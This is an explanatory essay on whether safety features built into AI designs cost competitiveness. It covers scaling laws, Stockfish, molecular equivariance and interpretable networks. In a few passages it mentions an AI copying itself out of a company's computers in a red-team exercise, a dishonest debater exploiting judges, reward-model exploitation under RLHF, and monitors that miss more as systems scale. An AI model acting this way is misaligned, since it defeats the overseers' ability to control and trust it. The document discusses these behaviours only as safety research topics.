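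The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later additions, that tool AIs would lose in competition with agent AIs. The economic half of the argument is that human involvement limits the gains from a better program. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. People also become worse at checking as they come to rely on the machine. In "advanced chess", where people play with programs' help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games. Customers also prefer results to advice, as a passenger would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it.

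Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source gets more from the same resources. An agent can always decline to act and give advice instead, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument compares the best possible systems and assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Many of the choices on Gwern's list also seem harmless, since a network that picks its own training examples need not have power over the outside world. A reader who worked in high-frequency trading made this point, and added that trading programs are among the most autonomous in use but can take only a narrow range of actions.

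Language models at first looked like a counterexample, since they acquire most of their abilities by predicting a fixed body of text. Companies then began turning them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and to what users want. So far the economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well. It supports the third premise, that people will choose the more capable system over the safer one. This support doesn't depend on the bitter lesson, because a tool that learned everything from data would lose to an agent just as a hand-built tool would. However, Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption.

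### The tax that buyers tolerate

There is little evidence on how much buyers will give up for safety. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the market for language models, because customers can switch suppliers easily. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted those competitors. Leike conceded that the products differed in several other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

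His evidence about InstructGPT suggests the opposite. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so alignment training more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size. But they were judging how useful the answers were, and the comparison did not account for content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. The result shows that buyers value a model that does what they ask, but it is little evidence of what they would pay to avoid a catastrophe.

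A rough calculation helps explain why tolerance might vary so much. Suppose an AI system costs $1 per task and makes a mistake on 2% of tasks, and each mistake costs the buyer $50. A safer system that makes mistakes on 1% of tasks saves the buyer an average of 50 cents per task, so a buyer who cares only about money should accept a tax of up to 50%. If each mistake costs only $1, the saving is one cent and the limit is 1%. The limit is also 1% if each mistake does $50 of damage but $49 of it falls on strangers, even though the safer system then prevents as much damage as in the first case.

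More reliability can make things worse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which some progress on alignment makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* recommends looking for methods that serve the public in the long run and also make the company money in the short run. Such methods should be easiest to find for everyday errors, because these annoy customers. The third premise therefore looks weak for everyday errors and much stronger for rare disasters, where most of the loss would fall on people who never bought the product. Laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause would change these incentives.

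Some AI systems are not for sale. Leike suggested that those used for alignment research could bear a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times. If the research for a new model would otherwise cost 1% of the model's development, a tax of 1,000% would raise that only to 11%. Delay would still matter, because the research has to keep pace with more capable models.

### Designing for a race or for limits

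People around Conjecture, an AI safety company, object that the demand for a low tax takes the race between developers for granted. Conjecture's own proposal, Cognitive Emulation, would build AI that works in steps people can follow. It assumes that governments have agreed on limits and can stop anyone from building a cheaper, unsafe system elsewhere, so it does not try to be cheap enough for companies to adopt willingly. According to a former intern, Conjecture thinks that AI companies have made their plans look like the natural course of events, and that safety researchers who accept those plans consider only measures that fit them, which may not be enough. The intern cited the international ban on human cloning research and US control of nuclear research in the Second World War as evidence that governments can restrain a technology.

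The objection has some merit as a criticism of the standards themselves. Christiano's condition that alignment should not restrict developers' choice of technique would exclude most safe-by-design approaches before anyone had measured how competitive they are. Hubinger's overview covers only proposals that use machine learning, and explicitly leaves out fundamentally different approaches to AI and global agreements not to build it. Its comparison therefore omits uncompetitive designs that would work under such an agreement.

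The usual reply is that a safe design offers no protection if nobody adopts it. Hubinger illustrates this with a proposal to do nothing, which could never directly cause a catastrophe but would not change where the world was heading. Earlier, in 2016, Christiano considered what would happen if everyone agreed to use only handicapped AI systems that people could control. Anyone in the agreement could gain by cheating, and if the forbidden systems were very powerful, a few cheats might quickly overtake the honest majority. He thought the world could probably cope, but with a significant risk of trouble.

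In December 2022 Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture compared forecasts of the share of total investment that would go to alignment. Christiano guessed 5% to 50%, depending on how severe the risks looked, and Alfour guessed 1% to 5%. This difference helps to explain the disagreement. If Alfour is right, developers will voluntarily pay for very little safety, which is a reason to seek either a very cheap method or, as Conjecture chose to do, a law.

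Hubinger's reply therefore works only against a design with no route to adoption, and legislation is one such route. Under enforced limits, a safe design only has to match the best system the law permits, which may be far less capable than the best anyone could build. A low alignment tax would still help, because it reduces the reward for cheating and makes the limits easier to agree on. If the limits come too late or some countries ignore them, a design with a low tax can still spread through the market, while one with a high tax will depend on developers willing to lose money.

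## Structure that encodes knowledge and structure that uses computation

The safety tax on a design can change as computers become cheaper, depending on what its structure does with extra computation. Assuming that safety structure holds a system back, as built-in chess knowledge did, overlooks this difference between kinds of structure.

Some structure encodes what people know about a system's subject. If a chess programmer writes a rule that a rook on an open file is worth an extra quarter of a pawn, the rule is the same on a slow machine as on a fast one. Other structure lets a system use more computation to get better results. A procedure that searches through possible moves doesn't specify how much a rook is worth, and a faster machine lets it look further ahead.

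Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, is mostly structure that uses computation. For each word in a text, the network scores how relevant every other word is, then averages the information they carry, weighted by those scores. Designers fix this procedure, but training determines which words count as relevant. A proof checker also uses computation. It compares each step of a formal proof with a fixed list of rules and works equally well whether a student or a large AI system found the proof.

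The winning methods in Sutton's cases all contained structure that uses computation. Chess and Go programs searched trees of moves. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each depending only on the one before, which keeps the calculation manageable. Sutton accepts this kind of structure. He recommends building in methods that can discover things and leaving out what people have already discovered, so his lesson gives no reason to expect that every designed part will lose.

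Convolution is harder to classify because it both encodes knowledge about images, including the fact that neighbouring pixels matter most, and saves computation. If a layer maps one image 200 pixels square to another, and every output pixel can depend on every input pixel, it needs 40,000 × 40,000 weights, or 1.6 billion. A convolution with a filter three pixels square needs nine weights and reuses them across the image. This saves so much computation that the designer can use thousands of filters. When one component does both jobs, only measurement can show whether it will help or hinder a larger system.

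### Head starts and slopes

When researchers train the same kind of network with more and more computation, its error often falls along a curve of the form

L = a·C^(−b)

where L is the error and C is the amount of computation. The number a is the error at C = 1, and b determines how quickly the error falls. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which removes 11% of it.

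In these terms, Sutton's claim is that built-in knowledge lowers a, which gives a head start, but leaves the system with a smaller b than a general method has. Suppose a system with built-in knowledge has a = 8 and b = 0.05, and a general system has a = 10 and b = 0.06.

| Computation C | Error with built-in knowledge | Error of the general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 10^3 | 5.66 | 6.61 |
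| 10^6 | 4.01 | 4.37 |
| 10^9 | 2.84 | 2.88 |
| 10^12 | 2.01 | 1.91 |

The curves cross where 8·C^(−0.05) equals 10·C^(−0.06). Rearranging gives C^0.01 = 1.25, so C = 1.25^100, or about 5 × 10^9. If the general system's b were 0.07 instead of 0.06, the curves would cross at 1.25^50, or about 7 × 10^4, which is lower by a factor of about 70,000.

Researchers can easily miss the crossing in a short experiment. If they stop at C = 10^6, the system with built-in knowledge will have the lower error in every comparison. The general system's error falls from 25% higher to 9% higher over that range, but each tenfold increase in computation narrows the ratio by only about 2%, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. Even if the researchers measure the difference between the exponents as 0.01 ± 0.005, the crossing could lie anywhere from 3 × 10^6 to 2 × 10^19.

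Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten network designs and found that the best one could differ from one scale to another. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that convolutional networks matched the responses of primate visual areas quite well even before training. Less constrained networks needed much more data to do so, but the difference shrank as the data grew. The study measured similarity to the brain, so it does not show which network performs better on visual tasks.

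When the exponent b is small, offsetting even a modest safety tax takes much more computation. With b = 0.05, a safe system whose error is 5% higher than its rival's at any given amount of computation needs 1.05^20, or about 2.7, times as much computation to match it. If its error is 25% higher, it needs about 87 times as much. On a task where b is 0.4, offsetting the same 5% takes only 13% more computation. A developer therefore needs to know b to judge how much a safety feature that raises error by 5% affects competitiveness.

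The formula does not imply that built-in knowledge must worsen b. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, traced the exponents to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways examples can vary. Structure that removes some irrelevant variation from what a network has to learn might therefore improve b as well as a. If so, built-in knowledge would become more valuable as systems grow.

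### A chess program that kept its search

Stockfish, an open-source program that dominates computer-chess tournaments, has changed how it combines knowledge and computation several times. Until 2020, it scored positions with a formula that experts wrote from chess concepts and tuned through testing. It used these scores in an alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already found.

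Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how, in August 2020, developers added a small neural network that could evaluate positions in place of the formula, and kept the search. In 60,000 fast test games against the formula, the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543. The gap grew as the network improved. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post, puts the final gap at about 250 Elo, at which the stronger side scores about 81% of the available points. Developers deleted the formula in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

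So far this history fits Sutton's bitter lesson, but designed chess knowledge then returned in the network's inputs. In January 2026, Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. Later that year, Stockfish 19 removed the redundant threat inputs and added others that describe pairs of pawns. Each release gained up to about 45 Elo points, though other changes also contributed.

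A large enough network could presumably work out the threats from the positions of the pieces. But on the best hardware Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions a second, which leaves very little time for each one, so it probably helps to give the network facts that are quick to calculate. The network's design also relies on the fact that a typical move changes little on the board, so the program updates only part of the calculation. This knowledge about chess is used only to save computation for the search.

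Stockfish's developers no longer decide what a position is worth, but they still choose the network's inputs and how the program searches. This is mildly encouraging for safety by design. Engineers may be able to restrict a system's inputs, or the procedure around it, without prescribing its answers and making it less competitive, as chess experts did with their programs.

### Symmetry taken out and put back

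Sutton includes symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, so they offer a direct test of the lesson. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. An ordinary network that takes coordinates as input has to learn this rule from examples. An equivariant network satisfies it exactly, because its designers allow only operations that preserve the symmetry.

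AlphaFold 3 is the best-known case against building symmetry into a network. The system, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) found that the network did not need built-in symmetry under rotation and shifting. They left it out for simplicity and instead trained the network on randomly rotated and shifted examples.

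AlphaFold 3 keeps a good deal of other structure. It maintains a separate description of how each pair of units in the molecule is related, and refines these descriptions through 48 successive blocks. It still compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, though with much less processing than before, and it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. The new method for placing atoms tended to generate plausible structure in parts of a protein that have none. The developers greatly reduced this problem by adding training examples that an earlier version of AlphaFold had predicted, so some of AlphaFold 3's knowledge came, as data, from a more heavily designed system.

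Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, removing the pair descriptions, the evolutionary comparisons and the built-in symmetry. Its largest network, which has three billion weights and uses standard transformer blocks, came close to the best specialised systems. But most of its roughly nine million training structures were predictions by other models, and only about 160,000 came from experiments. It also relies on a separate language model of proteins. SimpleFold therefore shows that a general network can learn what specialised systems worked out, but not that those systems were unnecessary.

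*Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Genesis Molecular AI, describes a system for predicting how drug molecules fit into proteins. The company put symmetry back by using an equivariant module to place atoms, partly because experimental data are scarce. On one public benchmark, Pearl produced an accurate and physically possible result within five attempts in 85.2% of cases, against 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. The company also added large amounts of synthetic data and a new way to supply known structures as templates, so symmetry may explain only part of the difference.

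Controlled comparisons are more informative. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects fall and collide. One had symmetry under rotation, shifting and reflection built in. Over training budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, the fitted curves relating loss L to training compute C were L = 1.03·C^(−0.268) for the plain transformer and L = 0.14·C^(−0.236) for the symmetric one.

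The symmetric transformer had about half the plain transformer's error at every budget. On the fitted curves, the plain transformer's error is 2.3 times as high at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as high at the largest. If extended, the curves cross near 10^27 operations, about a hundred times what the largest language models of the time had used. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the curves may never cross. This is the same difficulty as in the worked example, even though the study was careful and covered a thousandfold range of computation.

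Two further results weaken the case for building in symmetry. When data were scarce, the plain transformer became as data-efficient as the symmetric model if it trained on randomly transformed copies of the same examples and made enough passes through them. The comparison also measures computation by counting arithmetic operations, and two models with the same count could differ by up to ten times in training time. Ten times the computation would cut the plain transformer's error by a factor of about 1.9, so a slow implementation of the symmetric model could cancel nearly all of its advantage.

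A later study, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), found that symmetry becomes more valuable with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. All four networks repeatedly update their representation of each atom using information from its neighbours.

| Network | Geometry it handles by design | a | b |
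|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 0.928 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | directions | 0.775 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.488 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | more complex geometric quantities | 0.703 | 0.403 |

Ten times the computation removes 28% of the plain network's error and 60% of eSEN's. On these curves, eSEN, which has the most elaborate geometry, starts behind GemNet-OC and overtakes it at about C = 12. This is the reverse of the pattern Sutton described. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, which answers the main doubt about the earlier study.

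They also tried teaching the plain network the symmetry by penalising it during training whenever its answers for rotated copies were wrong. The penalty increased the compute needed for training and left b unchanged. Building the property in therefore had a different effect at scale from training the network towards it. If the same were true of some safety properties, it would be a strong argument for safety by design, but nobody has shown that the result extends from molecular geometry to safety.

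It is also unclear why the slopes differ so much. A molecule of 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and ignoring its orientation removes only three degrees of freedom. As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note, a theory based only on the dimension of the data would hardly predict such a large effect.

Their plain network was not a transformer, because ordinary transformers became unstable when they scaled them up for this task. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues got one to work on data from the same collection in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). They gave it only the atoms' types and coordinates, and general facts such as total charge. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of their distance, as electrostatic force does. It dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of specialised networks set a cutoff by hand.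 With a billion weights, the transformer performed nearly as well as a physics-based network trained with the same data and the same amount of computation. The large gap in the table may therefore be partly due to a weak plain network.

Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) survey this work in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* and conclude that the evidence conflicts. They say built-in symmetry often gives a steeper curve without better accuracy on small datasets, so it can lack the head start that Sutton concedes that human knowledge provides. But symmetric networks tend to run more slowly and need more careful tuning, and in industry engineers' time is often scarcer than computation. They also point out that transformers have a symmetry of their own. Unless designers add information about order, shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs.

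These results show that built-in knowledge does not always leave a system with a worse slope, so the first premise is not a universal law. The relevant difference between rotational symmetry and most chess knowledge may be that the symmetry is exactly true. A rule about rooks is right in many positions but wrong in some, and a stronger player needs to know the exceptions. No molecule violates rotational symmetry, so a network loses nothing by being unable to represent violations.

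### Where the human effort goes

A week after Sutton published his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning still needs human ingenuity, but in different places. People still design the network and its training, label the data, and build special chips. His example was a driving network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect and label enough images for the network to learn to do so. Brooks counts both as building in knowledge, and wants comparisons to include the total cost.

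SimpleFold's borrowed training data fit this description well. But human effort spent on a general method helps with more problems, because the same transformer design works for text, images and molecules, while a colour-correction stage helps only with vision. Brooks also thought the cost of ever more computation made the approach unsustainable. Companies have kept paying it, so that part of his reply looks weaker now.

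Others have replied that the lesson depends on the subject. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once researchers enforce the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. On that view, a formal model of an electrical circuit should remain useful longer than a formal model of human values.

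One argument for hybrids is that a method can lose overall and still be useful. *The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong*, a forum post, gives the example of quicksort, a standard algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it into smaller ones. Simpler methods are faster on very short lists, so practical versions of quicksort switch to one of them when the pieces are small enough. This saves time even on a list of a million items, because quicksort breaks it into many short ones. The post criticizes AI researchers for discarding such methods once scaling catches up, instead of combining them with scaling.

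Developers are sometimes right to discard the hand-designed parts of a hybrid. Stockfish included both a handwritten evaluation formula and a neural network for three years, until its developers removed the formula because it was no longer worth keeping. A hybrid lasts only if each part still does something better or more efficiently than the other. Proof checkers and backup controllers are more likely to remain useful than the chess formula was, because they do a different job from the learned system.

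Language models are also hybrids in Brooks's sense, which is why Sutton doubts whether they are an instance of his lesson. If a system that learns mainly from its own experience overtakes them, they may come to be seen as a method that relied on human knowledge. A safe design built around a language model could then become obsolete along with the model, for reasons unrelated to its safety features.

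### Improve, hold or decay

Engineers can measure a safety feature in the same way as a symmetry. They would build systems of several sizes with and without the feature. At each size, they would record how much extra computation the protected system needs to match the unprotected one, and how many dangerous failures the feature prevents. The results would show whether the protection improves, holds or decays as computation grows, and how much extra computation it requires.

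In *The Sweet Lesson*, Jesse Hoogland proposes looking for safety methods that protect better as they use more computation. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a longer exchange should make people more confident that the training rewards honesty. Another is a contest between a red team, which tries to make an AI system do something harmful, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, and a blue team, which tries to prevent this. The longer the teams play, the better they can estimate the risk. Hoogland also includes tools that explain how a network works by finding its most important parts first, so that extra computation goes into the remaining detail.

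One reader asked what was new in Hoogland's proposal, since people already speak of "scalable" alignment. Someone replied that "scalable oversight" means extending human-level supervision to systems more capable than people, which is not necessarily the same as turning computation into safety. The reply added that such methods often do improve with computation, but that their designers hope for this without stating it as a goal. Hoogland's proposal makes this improvement a requirement that experiments can check.

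More computation only brings a procedure closer to the result it converges on, and that result may not be safe. In a debate, for example, a dishonest side might learn to make arguments too complicated for anyone to refute, and a longer debate would then not help. Hoogland therefore wants theory to establish what a procedure converges on, and experiments to check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions.

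Another reader described a method whose protection can decay. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the main model to score well on it. As training continues, the score keeps rising, but the answers eventually get worse because the main model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A larger reward model reduces this gap between score and quality, so whether the protection decays depends partly on which network gets the extra computation.

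Other features should keep working as AI systems become more capable. A proof checker accepts the same proofs regardless of the size of the system that found them, and a mechanical limiter keeps a car below 100 km/h whatever network is driving. A written rule is less certain to hold for an AI agent with many possible actions, because a more capable agent may find more ways to follow the rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

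A useful criterion, from a reader of Brooks's essay, is that encoded knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. Rotational symmetry meets this criterion exactly, and a speed limiter nearly does, since few good journeys require driving at 150 km/h. Requiring an AI system to reason in plain English may rule out more and more good solutions as systems discover ideas that are hard to express in English. Such a feature might protect people just as well in a larger system but limit its performance too much to be worth using.

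Small tests can mislead here, as they do with capability. Suppose one monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions in a small system, and its miss rate doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, while another always misses 5%. The first is better in the small system, but the two are about equal after a 200-fold increase in computation, and the first misses 16% after a 10,000-fold increase. Because a single test can't show this trend, developers would have to test at several sizes to estimate it, and again with each new generation of models to see whether it continues.

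## Neural networks built to be interpretable

Requiring a network to be interpretable does not build human expertise into it, so the requirement can hold the network back only by limiting what it learns. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much this holds networks back.

Each neuron in a network adds up weighted signals from other neurons and passes on one number, its activation. Networks are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron is often active for unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron belongs to many patterns.

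The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups the attempts to prevent this by design under five principles. Experiments on two of them, sparsity and alignment with human concepts, provide the most evidence about how building in interpretability affects a model's competitiveness.

### Forcing most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They set the number of weights to keep, while training determined which ones were largest. They started with all the weights and lowered that number over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest networks. A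 neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

To test whether people could understand the resulting network, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks that require it to choose between two continuations of a program. In one, it must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines which operation can follow.

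For each task, a second procedure prunes the network to look for the smallest part, called a circuit, that can still perform the task. The procedure freezes all the other nodes (neurons and similar small components) at their average activation, so that they carry no information about the particular input. It aims for a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

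The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which closing mark the network predicts.

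A circuit for nested lists gave better evidence of understanding, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a weakness in the network. The network must close each list with either one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, then applies a threshold to the average. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the network to make mistakes on very long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

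Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network with the same overall loss. But the researchers fully worked through only a few circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even these circuits cover only part of what their components do. The circuit for quotation marks uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. For nested lists, the main components have 283 connections, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217.

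### The price of sparsity

In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but makes the network worse at predicting code. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, because the training procedure can select from more possible connections. This is the kind of improvement with scale that Hoogland looks for. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

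Their sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary networks of similar ability. Much of the problem is hardware. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either multiply many zeros or use its slower units. A purpose-built chip would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, leaving less room for arithmetic units.

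Better training methods could recover some of the loss, for instance by preventing neurons from going permanently inactive. But Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

With the exponent b = 0.05 from the earlier worked example, a 100-fold loss of computing efficiency raises error by 26%, and a 1,000-fold loss raises it by 41%. If the price of computing halves every two years, a sparse network today can do what an ordinary one could do for the same money 13 to 20 years ago. Cheaper computing doesn't close this gap, because the ordinary network gets cheaper at the same rate. Leike thought a performance tax of up to 100 times might be acceptable for AI systems used in alignment research, and the tax for weight sparsity starts at about that level.

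Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse networks to study ordinary ones instead. They trained sparse networks alongside an ordinary network, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They propose training such a pair on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, where the sparse network would only have to be readable.

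Another form of sparsity may carry a smaller penalty. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer network on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block to be active at a time, without making the weights sparse. A language model then described each neuron from examples and used the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% for chance.

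However, the ordinary network needed only an eighth as many neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that going from 64 active neurons to eight requires layers only 2.3 times as wide, and they hope that large models can accommodate this with little extra computation. But their network still has to calculate all 8,192 values to find the eight largest, and a model that writes simple stories is far from a commercial product.

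### Readable circuits that mislead

A circuit can be easy to read and still misrepresent the network. One researcher repeated OpenAI's experiment on three English-language tasks and confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits. But the pruning procedure could also find circuits for tasks the network had never learned. In one task, the network had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher replaced the correct answers with nonsense, using "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still produced a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the original task.

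Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The circuits were pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman. On those, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full network was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong. Anyone who trusted one of those circuits would have misjudged how the network behaves in a new situation, which is what safety engineers most need to know.

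The researcher blamed the pruning and drew no conclusion about sparse training itself. The replication also switched nodes off, whereas the original experiment froze them at their average value. The original method may give larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit ruins the network's performance on the task. They also acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which the irrelevant nodes can take any of their normal values.

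In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed most, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if it covered no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text.

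About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse networks passed the test reliably. In a pair of networks with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the ordinary one. For Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, the figure was 0.4%. Since the test involves no pruned circuits, these results are good evidence that sparse training makes networks more readable. But most of the sparse networks' nonzero weights still have no reliable short description, and a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

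### When readability is free

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her best evidence came from tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. On such data, she said, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones once the columns are properly prepared. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use.

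Rudin also had a general reason to expect this. Many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough for people to understand. Finding that model may take work, but using it doesn't reduce accuracy. For problems like these, including credit scoring, the premise that structure built in for safety makes a system perform worse looks false.

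Interpretable models are harder to build for language because a single token, like a single pixel, means very little, so the network has to build its own concepts. Nobody knows whether an interpretable model as capable as a black box exists for language, or how to find one. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), reports that interpretable designs typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Rudin's argument is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show that an interpretable model can match a frontier language model.

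### A language model with a layer of concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network base its answer on concepts that people have chosen. A bird classifier, for example, would first estimate features such as wing colour and beak shape, then identify the species from those estimates alone. The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model.

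Before training, the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts. An added module then rewrites the network's last internal state h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k combines the labelled concepts, u combines unnamed concepts that the network learns by itself, and ε is the remainder. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of every possible next word splits exactly into the same three parts. If the word "goal" has a score of 6, for example, 4 might come from the concept of football, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder.

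Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The figures are average percentage scores, before and after training to follow instructions.

| Model | Before (seven tests) | After (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
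| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because it comes within about 10% of the other models' average in the first column, even though those models used two to 16 times as much training computation. In the second column, Steerling is about 20 points behind the better models. Neither column isolates how much the concepts reduce performance, because Steerling's main training run also included little mathematics and code, and a badly chosen training schedule damaged its general knowledge, some of which later training restored.

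In a more useful, controlled experiment, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small, fixed penalty, but the fitted curves are steeper with the module. The exponent b rises from 0.060 to 0.070 for models that predict the next word, and from 0.053 to 0.072 for models that fill in missing words, as Steerling does.

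Madsen and colleagues caution that the steeper slope exaggerates how quickly performance improves with size. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling, which puts the small models at a disadvantage. Extended to Steerling's size, the simple curve predicts a loss of 2.25 and a more flexible curve predicts 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72. The results are evidence against a performance penalty that grows quickly with scale, but Guide Labs did not train a matching ordinary model, so the size of the gap at eight billion weights is unknown.

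Steerling's concepts, including the unnamed ones, account for about 88% of its output, by the magnitude of their contributions. Guide Labs tried leaving out the remainder, ε, but put it back because the model lost too much ability. The concepts also worked poorly at first for steering the model. When researchers tried to push it towards particular concepts, about a third never became active. It responded better only after special training.

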